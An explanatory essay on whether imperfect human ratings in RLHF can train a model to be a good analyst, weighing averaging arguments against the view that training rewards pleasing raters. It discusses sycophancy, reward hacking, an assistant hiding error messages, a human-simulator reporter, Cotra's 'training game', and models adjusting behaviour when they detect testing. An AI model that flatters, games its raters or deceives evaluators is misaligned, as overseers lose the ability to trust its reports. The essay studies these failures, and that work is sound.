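# Can imperfect human raters train a model to be a good analyst?

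## How ratings train an analyst model

An analyst answers a question from incomplete evidence and tells the reader how sure to be of the answer. The question may be whether a firm will repay its debts, or what a foreign government intends. Readers rely on analysts largely because they cannot do the work first-hand. Martin, in *ai and expertise*, describes intelligence work as delegation: decision-makers who cannot sit in on another country's deliberations, or watch its missile sites, hand over both the observing and the sense-making to an intelligence service. (Martin is the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst.)

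Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write reports of this kind, and developers train them partly on human ratings. Raters, the people who judge a model's output for training, compare its answers, and training makes the model more likely to write the sort they preferred. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters reward answers that look right, which can be wrong. Researchers disagree about whether such ratings can still produce a good analyst, and much of the disagreement depends on how the training works.

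### What good analysis is, and why it is hard to see

Analysis is good when its conclusions are accurate, the writer's confidence in them matches the evidence, and the reasons given support them. Professional standards are similar. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets standards for analysis across the US intelligence agencies in its directive *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the director approved again in June 2023, according to the web page *IC Analytic Standards*. The directive calls for accurate judgments, logical argument, attention to alternative hypotheses and a statement of how likely an event is. It defines "likely" as 55 to 80% and "very likely" as 80 to 95%. It also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to lower the risk of being wrong, so they can't meet the standards by being vague.

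Calibration is how closely an analyst's stated confidence matches how often the statements prove true. If a calibrated analyst calls a hundred events 70% likely, about seventy of them happen. But an analyst who predicts the average default rate for every firm is well calibrated and still nearly useless to a client who wants to know about a particular firm.

For example, a client might be sure that a firm will default on its debt. The evidence supports a 70% chance, meaning that about seven in ten firms in the same position would default. Memo A gives a 95% chance, in line with the client's view. Memo B gives a 70% chance and lists events that could prevent a default, such as a new loan or the sale of a division.

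Memo B is the better analysis, but a rater might well prefer memo A because it is decisive and confirms what the client already believes. Memo A also gets the direction right, since default is more likely than not in both memos. A rater who checks only the direction would find nothing to mark down. Memo B's list of things that could save the firm is probably its most useful part for someone with money at stake, but a rater can read it as hedging.

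The rater would have to work through the evidence to see what is wrong with A, and that takes time. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on professional tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. Experienced people from the same occupations compared the results without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour, and even then two experts agreed only 71% of the time.

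Waiting for the outcome is only a limited help. The debt may not fall due for years, and some questions, such as why a government acted as it did, may never get a public answer. Even a known outcome is only a single event. If the firm defaults, which has a 70% chance of happening, memo A looks better than memo B, although the evidence never justified memo A's 95%. The overconfidence can be detected only across many such memos, when firms given a 95% chance of default actually default about 70% of the time.

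The rater also often knows less than the model, which may have read hundreds of pages of accounts and loan agreements while the rater reads a two-page memo. A written checklist does not remove this difficulty. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* reports two controlled experiments that found practical limits on how reliably people can apply the directive's criteria to intelligence products. The article also notes that the checklist depends on the assumption that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments.

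### From comparisons to a score

Developers collect comparisons because, as Lambert writes in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, people can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Lambert adds that developers turn to preferences when no right answer is available to check against. Forecasts only partly fit this description. The firm will either default or not, but nobody knows which when the rater compares the memos.

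*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the procedure into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the language model against the reward model. The classic case is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) began with GPT-3, which had learned to predict text from the internet, and first trained it to imitate answers written by paid contractors. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so four answers give six comparisons and nine give thirty-six.

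People cannot read everything a model writes during training, so developers fit a reward model: a model that learns to predict raters' judgements, and whose scores then stand in for the raters. It takes in a prompt and a report and returns a number, r. The link between the numbers and the raters' choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(raters prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

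The sigmoid function, σ, turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. If six in ten raters choose memo A over memo B, the best-fitting scores put A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If nine in ten choose A, the gap is about 2.2. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability. Fitting adjusts the reward model, over tens of thousands of comparisons, so that the answers raters chose score higher than the ones they rejected.

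This calculation does not include the true chance of default. The reward model learns only from the raters' choices, which do not record whether a rater preferred A for its confidence, its agreement with the client or its prose. Lambert lists some of the factors that the single score has to combine, including honesty, tone, format, length and the annotator's own culture. The formula also assumes that answers can be scored on a single scale. Real preferences may shift with the wording of the question, or run in a circle that no set of scores can reproduce, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

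Developers therefore measure and reward approval as a proxy for the good analysis they want. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, bluntly called the reward model "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison, 2024). The reward model's score is itself only an estimate of approval. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on raters whose choices had not been used in training, the models predicted the preferred answer about 70% of the time. A memo can thus earn a high score because raters would wrongly approve of it, or because the reward model wrongly predicts that they would.

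### From the score to a trained model

In the last step, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. On its own, this would push the model towards whatever text scores highest, including odd text unlike anything the raters saw. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score for drifting from the model's starting behaviour. They wanted to limit over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls.

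Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal of this step as

average reward − (1/β) × drift

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The probabilities with which a model gives each possible answer to a prompt are its policy. The policy that best meets the goal has an exact form:

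new policy(answer) = starting policy(answer) × exp(β × reward(answer)) / Z

Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training thus reweights what the model was already inclined to write, and an answer with no chance at the start keeps no chance. The number β (beta) sets the optimisation pressure, which is how hard training pushes the model towards high-scoring outputs and away from its starting behaviour. At β = 0 nothing changes. As β grows, the policy gathers on the highest-scoring answers. If the reward model scores memo A above memo B, every increase in β raises the odds of A relative to B, however small the gap in scores. (In the paper by Ouyang and colleagues the same letter stands for the strength of the penalty, so there a larger β means less pressure.)

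Real training algorithms only approximate this formula. Developers can also apply the pressure without retraining, by drawing N answers from the starting model and keeping the one with the highest score. A larger N then has a similar effect to a larger β. Ratings are usually combined with other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mix of reward signals for ChatGPT that covers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weight of each signal shapes the resulting model.

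### How raters go wrong

Random errors are mistakes that are independent across cases and raters, so averaging removes them. For example, a tired rater might misread a figure or click on the wrong memo. If every rater can see that memo B is better but makes such a mistake one time in five, B still wins 80% of the comparisons, and the reward model ranks it first. These errors waste data and narrow the gap between the memos' scores, but they don't change the order.

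Systematic error is a consistent mistake that raters share, so averaging doesn't remove it and a model can learn it. If most raters mistake confidence for competence, A wins the majority, and collecting ten times as many comparisons only makes the wrong ranking more certain. The instructions can cause such a pattern as easily as the raters' own psychology. Casper and colleagues mention annotators who were asked to pick text that met certain constraints and came to prefer evasive answers with little substance.

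Some rating errors occur because the rater cannot see what the judgement depends on. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which people watched flat images of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because on the screen that looked the same as reaching for it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example closer to office work, in which a software assistant can send error messages where the user will not see them. If the user takes the absence of error messages as a sign of success, the feedback rewards the assistant for hiding the failure.

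Lang and colleagues also analysed the general case of a rater who has sound goals, forms a belief about what happened from what is visible, and compares answers on that belief with only the ordinary noise of the Bradley–Terry formula. Even with unlimited comparisons, training then favours the policy whose results look best to that rater, whatever the results actually are. This can happen even if the rater is careful and has no bias towards flattery. In the example of the two memos, a rater who has never seen the loan agreements cannot tell a justified 95% from an unjustified one. Averaging ratings does not help, since raters who see the same things tend to make the same mistake. Better instructions do not help much either, because the rater needs to see more of the evidence.

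### Annotators, experts and users

The errors in ratings depend partly on who does the rating. Annotators are people paid to compare answers under written instructions. Ouyang and colleagues hired about forty, chose them by a screening test, and found that they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. These annotators had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the customer wanted. They also had to follow the developer's priorities. When helpfulness and truthfulness conflicted, they had to put helpfulness first during training and truthfulness first in the final evaluation. The data is also expensive. Lambert describes a typical contract of around $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown out.

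Expert feedback comes from people trained in the subject, who could check memo A against the firm's accounts if they had the accounts and an hour. But in the comparisons that Patwardhan and colleagues ran to test models, not to train them, experts weighed structure, style and format as well as accuracy. The model they rated highest, Claude Opus 4.1, stood out for its document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. The experts' 71% agreement with each other is close to the figure for the InstructGPT annotators, but the tasks differ too much for a comparison. Agreement is also a poor guide to accuracy, because raters can agree on the same mistake.

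User feedback comes from the people who asked the question, often as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users know best what they wanted, but their own beliefs are at stake. In the example, the user is the client who is already sure of a default. Users often can't see the evidence either. As Lang and colleagues point out, ChatGPT users rate answers without seeing the web pages the model drew on. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs data as an extra reward signal for its model GPT-4o, among other changes, and within days began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. Sycophancy means agreeing with what a person believes or wants, against the evidence or sound judgement. OpenAI concluded that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", though it blamed the combination of changes.

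Some researchers hold that imperfect ratings are good enough, because most slips cancel out over many comparisons, leaving mainly a preference for better work. Others hold that ratings teach a model to please its raters, because training rewards it for exploiting the mistakes they share. A third group would keep human judgement but give raters tools, critiques or access to the evidence, so that they can see the flaw in memo A. A fourth would replace ratings with outcomes where possible, scoring the memos once the firm has defaulted or survived.

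## The view that imperfect ratings are good enough

On this view, a model can become a good analyst even though its raters are often wrong. The view rests on four premises: many of the raters' mistakes cancel out, the model has a concept of accurate analysis before anyone rates its work, people judge reports more easily than they write them, and neural networks often learn the intended rule from messy data.

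Two online dialogues contain much of the case for this view. In Zack Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a hopeful character called Simplicia argues with Doomimir, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), Eli Tyre asks John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, why slightly wrong ratings would be disastrous. Their exchange starts from a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors" and that a powerful AI trained to maximise their ratings would be deadly. The worry about an analyst model is only that its reports will be wrong, but most of the argument still applies.

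### Mistakes that average out

Suppose that 25 raters compare memo A with memo B, and each independently picks the better memo 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least 13 of them are, and the chance of that is

P(majority right) = Σ C(25, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(25−k), for k from 13 to 25, ≈ 0.85

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose which k raters are right. With 101 such raters the chance is about 98%. Mathematicians know this as Condorcet's jury theorem, and it works just as well in reverse. If memo A's confident tone misleads all the raters, so that each picks the better memo only 40% of the time, the majority of 25 is right about 15% of the time. With 101 raters it is right about 2% of the time.

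Developers rarely pay for 25 ratings of the same pair. The averaging happens mostly inside the reward model, which fits one set of scores to many similar comparisons. If careful raters would choose B with probability q, and random slips reverse a fraction e of the choices, then B wins with probability

q′ = e + (1 − 2e)q

With q at 80% and e at 20%, B still wins 68% of the time. The gap between the fitted scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but B still has the higher score for any e below one half.

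Averaging also works on reports much like an analyst's. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) asked fifteen people with postgraduate training in the humanities to score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The raters used a rubric based on the US intelligence directive's standards. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, a single rater's reliability was 0.37, which counts as poor. Averaging three raters' scores raised it to 0.61, and averaging all fifteen raised it to 0.90.

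Marcoci and colleagues warn that consistent ratings need not be accurate, and their rubric is a good example. Its item on accurate judgments gave a report no points for an unclear judgment, one for a conditioned judgment and two for an unconditioned one. Memo A could well beat memo B on that scale, no matter how many raters took part.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give the averaging argument a modern form. They study training in which a fallible grader marks each answer as good or bad, and they define J as the share of good answers that the grader passes minus the share of bad answers that it passes. A grader that passes 70% of good answers and 60% of bad ones has a J of 0.1. In their model, the share p of bad answers to a prompt changes during training as

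dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

The learning rate η and the spread of the grades σ are both positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. When J is positive, the model gradually stops giving bad answers, and a poor grader only slows this down, but when J is negative, bad answers become dominant. The researchers tested this by training a small language model to write Python programs, using artificially corrupted grades. Its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative, as the equation predicts.

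For an analyst model, J may differ between kinds of question. A rater might have a positive J on arithmetic but a negative J on how confident a forecast should be. More ratings would then improve the model's arithmetic but worsen its judgment of how confident to be.

### Experiments with wrong labels

Simplicia's main evidence for the averaging premise is that image classifiers can learn from data in which most labels are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognize handwritten digits after mixing random labels in with the correct ones. With a hundred random labels for every correct one, their best network still identified 91% of the test digits correctly.

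In another test they added twenty noisy labels per clean one. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 14% of all the labels were correct, while each wrong digit made up less than 10%. Biasing the noisy labels towards particular wrong digits made little difference as long as the correct label stayed slightly more common than any wrong one. When the most common wrong label became as common as the correct one, accuracy in their plot fell from near 90% to about 50%, roughly what a coin toss between the two labels would give. They did not test a wrong label that was more common than the correct one, but a network that learns the most common label would learn the wrong one in that case.

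Simplicia asks why biased human ratings shouldn't likewise cause only "a small performance reduction". They might, if raters still choose the right answer more often than any other. But the noise in Rolnick and colleagues' experiments depended only on which digit an image showed, not on the particular image, whereas a rater's mistake usually depends on what the memo says. To reach 90% accuracy, the network also needed more clean labels as the noise increased, from about 2,000 with ten noisy labels per clean one to about 10,000 with fifty.

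Researchers have since run similar tests on preference data. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the winner and loser at random in a share of human comparisons and trained reward models on the result. With 10% swapped, the smaller model's accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point, and with 30% swapped it stayed above 61%. But the average gap between the winner's and loser's scores halved at about 16% swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. On a benchmark where guessing would score 50%, a reward model in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) scored 80% after training with a quarter of its labels randomised, close to its result with clean labels.

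Those errors were artificial. Real ratings with many mistakes can also help, though sometimes not by much. *RLTHF* (2025) describes training on two sets of human preferences in which a model estimated that 20 to 25% of the labels were wrong. The trained models still beat the models they started from, winning 59% of comparisons on one dataset but only 51% on the other. After the suspect labels were corrected, the win rates were 60% and 56%.

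*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) comes closest to stating the view as a result. The researchers trained a language model on programming problems and deliberately inverted some of the test results that served as its reward. With up to 20% of the results inverted, the model's performance fell by no more than one percentage point on average, and with 30% inverted it fell by about two. It fell substantially when 40% or more were inverted. Because there were few runs, the data are also compatible with a drop of nearly three points at 20%.

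Their errors were also unusually easy to overcome, because the researchers drew new ones each time the model saw a problem. An answer wrongly marked down once would probably be marked correctly the next time. But raters with a blind spot make the same mistake every time. Real annotation errors are often like this, and Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured how much they hurt accuracy. They checked 600 examples from a popular dataset of questions paired with database queries and found mistakes in 62% of the human-written answers. Five models trained on the original answers were 5 to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on corrected ones.

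The effect of rating mistakes also depends on which comparisons are mislabeled. When Wu swapped 30% of the labels, choosing the clearest pairs, the smaller reward model reversed 23% of its preferences. When he swapped the closest pairs instead, it reversed 40%, nearly as many as with random labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) covers errors whose likelihood depends on features of the answers, such as their length. Two standard methods that train directly on preferences deteriorated quickly as such errors became more common. Memos A and B agree on the direction but differ in their confidence, so many raters would find them a close call. An error rate of 20% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which comparisons were mislabeled.

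### A concept that the model already has

The digit networks had to learn everything from their labels. A language model has already learned, during pretraining and before anyone rates it, to predict an enormous amount of text, including audits, forecasts, inquiries into failed forecasts, and textbooks on evidence. To predict that text well, it has to learn some of the difference between a careful credit report and a sloppy one. Ratings then only have to identify a concept the model already has, which should take much less information than teaching it.

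Suppose the model has a thousand possible ways of writing reports, and we want to use raters' comparisons to single out one. A perfect comparison can at best halve the candidates, so the minimum is ten comparisons. If comparisons are wrong at random one time in five, each carries about 0.28 bits of information instead of one, and the minimum rises to about 36. If two in five are wrong, it rises to about 340, which is still far fewer than the tens of thousands that developers collect.

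Tyre similarly argues that because people have only a fuzzy concept of happiness, an AI doesn't need to learn an exact one. Examples only need to narrow the possible concepts to a range, and enough of them might limit that range in every way that matters. For an analyst, this would mean that ratings can leave prose style open as long as they settle whether confidence should follow the evidence.

Wentworth accepts that an AI would probably form a roughly human concept of happiness even without labelled examples, but argues that training wouldn't necessarily make it aim at that concept. "Accurate analysis" and "what raters approve of" fit most comparisons equally well. Where they differ, the ratings match what raters approve of, and the argument that a model learns to predict its raters starts from this. The 36 comparisons in the calculation above wouldn't solve this problem, because that calculation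 applies only if the errors are random.

Tyre answers that the model might learn simple rules, such as not hurting people, early in training, before it has learned the rating process in detail, and that these rules might persist. For an analyst, the simple rule could be to match confidence to the evidence, but sounding confident regardless of the evidence is at least as simple a rule.

Experiments in mathematics offer some evidence of how much a model can improve by using what it learned in pretraining. Earlier researchers trained a model on answers they believed were all wrong, and it still improved a great deal, which they attributed to reasoning patterns from pretraining. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of these answers were correct. Once the correct ones were removed, the training worked no better than rewarding the model merely for putting its answer in a box, and left it 8 to 10%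 less accurate than training on correct answers. So the model could make some use of what it already knew with almost no guidance, but correct labels still helped a good deal.

### Judging a report and writing one

A rater may never have thought that the firm could survive by selling a division, but once memo B mentions it, the rater can look up whether the firm has a division to sell. Ratings can therefore draw on more skill than the raters' own writing would show, which is why the third premise is appealing and why developers collect comparisons. Judging is also much quicker than writing, as it was for the experts in the GDPval tests.

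Comparing two memos can also help a rater see what one of them leaves out. A rater who saw only memo A might not notice that it ignores a possible new loan, but the omission is obvious once the rater has also read memo B.

The premise is weaker for the probability at the top of the memo. A rater can check a quotation or a sum in minutes, but to know that 95% is too high, they have to estimate the chance of default themselves, which is most of the analyst's job. It is just as hard for them to notice a fact that both memos omit.

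Plesner and colleagues ran a version of this test with models as judges. Instead of running the programs that their model wrote, they had a second model read each program and predict which tests it would pass. The model in training had 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. On a scale where 1 means passing every test, it scored 0.49 before training and reached 0.90 with real test results. With a judge of 30 billion parameters it reached 0.87, and with a judge of 4 billion, half its own size, it reached 0.70. These were single runs, and they don't isolate why one judge did better. Still, a weak judge was a lot better than none, and it cost twenty points compared with the truth. (Weak-to-strong experiments ask more directly whether a model can overtake its supervisor.)

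### Finding the intended rule

Simplicia argues that training can pick out the intended rule even when many other rules fit the same data and disagree everywhere else. If so, a limited set of rated memos might be enough to teach a model good analysis. The example is a small network that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2, from only some of the possible sums. When researchers looked inside, they found that it had placed the numbers around a circle and used trigonometry to read off the answer, which also gave the right results for sums it had never seen.

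Doomimir objects that messier tasks have no single correct solution. Simplicia responds with the example of word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Two programs trained on different texts produce lists that look nothing alike, yet the relations between words are very similar in both. Language evidently has enough structure to lead different systems to much the same solution.

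This is decent evidence that a model can fill the gaps between its examples. It is weaker evidence about how a model handles wrong examples, since all the sums the network saw were correct. A better comparison is a case that Simplicia concedes, in which a game-playing agent learned the wrong rule. The coin it was supposed to collect always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this. If confident memos are usually accurate, a model could similarly learn to sound confident whether or not it is right. A small number of confident but wrong memos might correct this, provided the raters mark them down.

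### Does the signal have to be right everywhere?

Wentworth's main objection to Tyre is that an approximate signal is harmless only if it is roughly right everywhere. If every possible memo's score is within ε of its true quality, the highest-scoring memo can be at most 2ε worse than the best one, since its own score may be ε too high and the best memo's score ε too low. Now suppose the scores are nearly perfect, except that one worthless memo in a thousand gets the top score. The average error hardly changes, but anyone who picks the highest-scoring of the thousand memos will pick the worthless one.

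Wentworth thinks human ratings are this far off in some cases. In one of Wentworth's everyday examples, visitors to a theme park may spend 95% of their time in queues, but the queues make up perhaps 30% of what they remember. Tyre adds that a measure can also mislead in less extreme cases. At twenty, Tyre set out to read more pages per day and predictably drifted towards lighter books.

Even so, Tyre repeatedly asks whether there is reason to expect ratings to be drastically wrong somewhere. Simplicia takes a similar line in Davis's dialogue. She finds the argument from systematic error plausible as philosophy, but says its force depends on facts about how deep learning works. One such fact is how hard training searches for high-scoring outputs. If one memo in a thousand is bad, someone who draws sixteen at random and keeps the highest scorer will encounter a bad one less than 2% of the time.

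The distribution of the errors matters too. A commenter on the exchange between Tyre and Wentworth had proved theorems on the subject with Drake Thomas. The commenter treats the score as true quality plus an error. If quality and error are independent, and extreme quality is more common than extreme error, even very strong selection for the score yields high quality. Another commenter doubted that real errors are independent of quality, and the first agreed that independence was probably the weakest assumption.

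Developers training an analyst can look for the bad regions by checking old memos against what later happened, and can add corrected comparisons where raters went wrong, which is the equivalent of moving the coin. Doomimir responds to the coin example by asking whether anyone could have named the failure in advance. Developers could name overconfidence in advance, because it is a familiar fault and a record of outcomes reveals it. A mistake that the raters and the developers share, on a question that never gets a public answer, would be much harder to find.

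## The view that ratings teach a model to please its raters

More ratings cannot remove a mistake that raters share. If a model learns to predict such a mistake, it can earn higher ratings than a model that simply gets things right. The argument that training will favour this has four steps:

1. Raters make mistakes that follow a pattern.
2. Where the rating and the truth differ, training rewards the rating.
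3. A capable model can learn to predict the rating, mistakes included.
4. Training therefore favours a model that aims at high ratings over a model that aims at the truth.

The best-known version is item 20 of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. Yudkowsky argues that because people give some mistakes high scores, the theory that best predicts their ratings is a theory of the people themselves. He attributes this to the environment rather than the learning algorithm, so a better algorithm would be more likely to find that theory.

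A commenter on *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* gives an example that a policy analyst might well face. Most people will say there is no limit to what we should spend to save a child from leukaemia, although there obviously is one. Raters might find a report callous if it gave a realistic figure, and a model could learn that from their ratings.

The pattern in raters' mistakes matters because a model can exploit only the mistakes it can predict. Suppose raters prefer the worse of two memos in a share m of comparisons, and a share s of those mistakes is predictable. A model that always writes the better memo wins 1 − m of its comparisons. A model that writes the worse memo whenever it predicts that raters will prefer it wins 1 − m + ms. If m is 20% and half the mistakes are predictable, the first model wins 80% of its comparisons and the second wins 90%. If the mistakes are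 all random, s is zero and the two models do equally well.

Yudkowsky and others who make this argument mainly fear that a very powerful AI would seize control of whatever produces its ratings, but a model can become a bad analyst long before it could do that.

John Wentworth, who defends item 20 in the exchange with Eli Tyre, points out that it describes what happens if a model optimizes hard for high ratings but leaves open whether training on ratings produces such a model. He grants that item 20 alone is compatible with training on labelled examples working well, so the first three steps could all be true and the conclusion still false.

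### Knowing what is accurate and aiming at it

To fill this gap, Wentworth distinguishes between a model having a concept and acting on it. A model has the concept of accuracy if some of its internal processing is organised around accuracy, so that the model can recognise an accurate report or work out what one would contain. It acts on the concept if it targets accuracy when choosing what to write.

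In the example of the two memos, a model that has processed the firm's accounts might estimate the chance of default at about 70% and also predict that this client would rather read 95%. The quality of the memo depends on which of these determines the figure the model reports.

As with happiness, Wentworth expects a model to learn the concept without aiming at it, because of the second step of the argument. (Yudkowsky, Wentworth adds, would probably doubt even that it learned the concept.)

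Wentworth thinks things might turn out all right if developers managed to aim an AI at even a "pretty good" concept of happiness. Omniscient raters would mostly remove the problem, since their ratings would always match the truth. Even then, training could not distinguish a model whose goal is accurate reports from one whose goal is ratings that indicate accurate reports, and the two might behave differently later.

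In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, the pessimist Doomimir makes the same point with an office analogy. A model has to represent a nice person to predict what one would write, but Doomimir sees no reason why that representation should control the whole system, any more than your beliefs about what your boss wants should control your brain. Simplicia replies that this assumes a separate planner that uses the model's knowledge, and language models aren't built that way: "The model is the model." If she is right, it may make little sense to ask which concept controls a current model, but we can still ask what the model writes when the ratings and the evidence conflict.

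### Predicting the rater or describing the firm

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, illustrated a related distinction in 2015 with software that labels videos. One program predicts the label a person would give, while another learns what things look like on video, much as a person does, and labels what is there. Both give the same label to ordinary videos of apples. But if a video shows only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it an apple, the first program might answer "apple", because a person might take the money.

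The program that training finds may depend on the kind of simplicity training favours. Christiano expected a search for simple programs to find the one that predicts people, and a search for small circuits to find the one that models the world. Training a neural network is not quite either kind of search, so this doesn't settle what a language model learns.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) developed the distinction into a research problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and picks a plan whose footage looks good to people. Some plans involve replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. To predict the footage from such a plan, the AI has to represent the tampering somehow, even though the footage won't reveal it.

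The developers would like to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there. They therefore add a "reporter", a part of the network that answers questions using the same internal computations as the predictions. They train it on plans simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and hope that it will also answer honestly about plans that nobody can follow. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training:

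- A direct translator takes what the AI has worked out about the vault and puts it into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person who watched the footage would believe, and gives that as the answer.

If people label every training case correctly, the two give the same answers on those cases. Christiano and colleagues think it isn't obvious which one training would produce. If people mislabel a case, the human simulator fits the data better because it copies the mistake.

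A direct translator would put the firm's chance of default at 70%. A human simulator might say 95%, if that is what the rater would conclude from a two-page memo without seeing the loan agreements. If the developers only used firms whose papers the raters had read in full, the two could earn the same ratings throughout training. Their answers would differ later, when a client had not read the papers.

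Christiano and colleagues look for any case in which a training method could fail, so the human simulator is a possibility they can't rule out, not a prediction. They are not very worried about occasional labelling mistakes, because they think a method that reliably found the direct translator from perfect data could probably tolerate some errors.

One remedy they consider is to take the answers from someone who knows more than the observer. One person operates the vault and tries to fool others who are watching. The camera's software might have a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. If the operator supplies the correct answer, a reporter that imitates the observer gets a lower score.

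However, a reporter could still do well by simulating a much more thorough observer, who checks all hundred flaws. The remedy therefore fails for Christiano and colleagues' purposes, because a powerful AI might use a trick that no person could understand. In credit analysis, simulating such an observer would be a considerable success, because a memo that told the client what an extremely thorough reader would conclude from the accounts and loan agreements would be much better than memo A.

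### Mistakes that nobody catches

Training can favour convincing mistakes even if the model has not learned how its raters think. In Tyre's account, people rating a model's own outputs penalise the misleading answers they catch and reward the ones they miss. Over many rounds, accidental misrepresentation could become sophisticated deception. Wentworth agrees that this is a serious problem but considers it separate from item 20.

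In a made-up example of this selection, half of a model's memos are sound, a quarter are obviously overconfident, and a quarter are overconfident but well argued. Raters approve 70% of the sound memos, since careful qualifications can read like hedging. They approve 10% of the obviously overconfident memos and 80% of the well-argued overconfident ones. Each round of training multiplies each type's share by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

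| Rounds of training | Sound | Obviously overconfident | Overconfident but well argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 61% | 4% | 35% |
| 3 | 57% | under 1% | 43% |
| 10 | 34% | under 1% | 66% |

The first round removes most of the obvious errors. But the share of overconfident memos that raters catch drops from 55% to 28%, so raters have less reason to suspect a problem just as the remaining errors become harder to see. By the tenth round, two-thirds of the memos are overconfident. If raters approved 90% of the sound memos instead of 70%, sound memos would prevail in the long run, because the outcome depends on whether raters prefer a sound memo to the most convincing bad one.

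Tyre considers having people rate a fixed collection of examples instead of the model's own work, so that no rater would reward a trick the model had just discovered. But Tyre concedes that the model in training could still learn to exploit the reward model that developers would build from those ratings.

### Better raters, and more kinds of them

In the *Appendices* to a 2022 essay, Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the diamond problem with Christiano, considers several ways to improve the feedback. She imagines a capable model called Alex, trained on a wide range of tasks with human feedback. She worries that Alex will "play the training game", which means doing whatever scores well instead of what its developers intended.

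One proposal is to use raters who know more than the people Alex is talking to. Alex might answer questions from people who believe that the Earth is flat, while people who know better rate its honesty. Or it might talk to third-graders while sixth-graders rate it, then to sixth-graders while ninth-graders rate it, and so on. This is meant to teach Alex that honesty is always safest. But the chain has to end with the best-informed people the developers can hire, and Alex could act as if those people rated everything. Cotra argues that if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s with the brightest scholars of the age, complete honesty would still not have earned the most reward. Similarly, a model rated by senior credit analysts could earn more reward by repeating whatever false beliefs credit analysts share.

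Developers could also require Alex to justify its conclusions. Cotra expects this to work well in mathematics and physics, where proofs and demonstrations are easy to produce and decisive. In policy or economics, evidence leaves far more room for interpretation, and people can be predictably wrong about which kinds of argument are good. She grants that persuasive arguments are probably more correct on average, but not reliably so. The same problem applies to the probability in a credit memo.

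A third idea, close to the averaging argument, is to use raters with very different beliefs so that their biases cancel. Cotra thinks this would help somewhat, because a model without information about its rater would gain less by tailoring its answer. But the model may pick up cues about the rater, and some tactics, such as flattery, work on nearly everyone. Variety could even make the problem worse. On a narrow set of tasks, a model can score well by following simple rules, and developers might conceivably arrange the tasks so that honesty always scores best. A wide range of tricky cases would more strongly encourage the model to work out what scores best in each case.

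Cotra also says she would change her mind if researchers showed that a model can recognise red, rewarded it for approaching red objects, and correctly predicted that it would approach purple ones instead. They would need many such results, in many areas, to show that training often fails to make a model use an ability that would earn it more reward. Training might then also fail to make a model use its ability to predict its raters. This test puts the burden of proof on the optimists. It seems just as fair to ask pessimists to predict which rating mistakes a model will learn, and then to check.

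### Signs that models can predict their evaluators

When Cotra wrote, she thought models lacked the creativity and the awareness of their situation to play the training game. That had apparently begun to change by November 2026, when Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano as saying that AI systems can become aware that someone is testing them, and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for.

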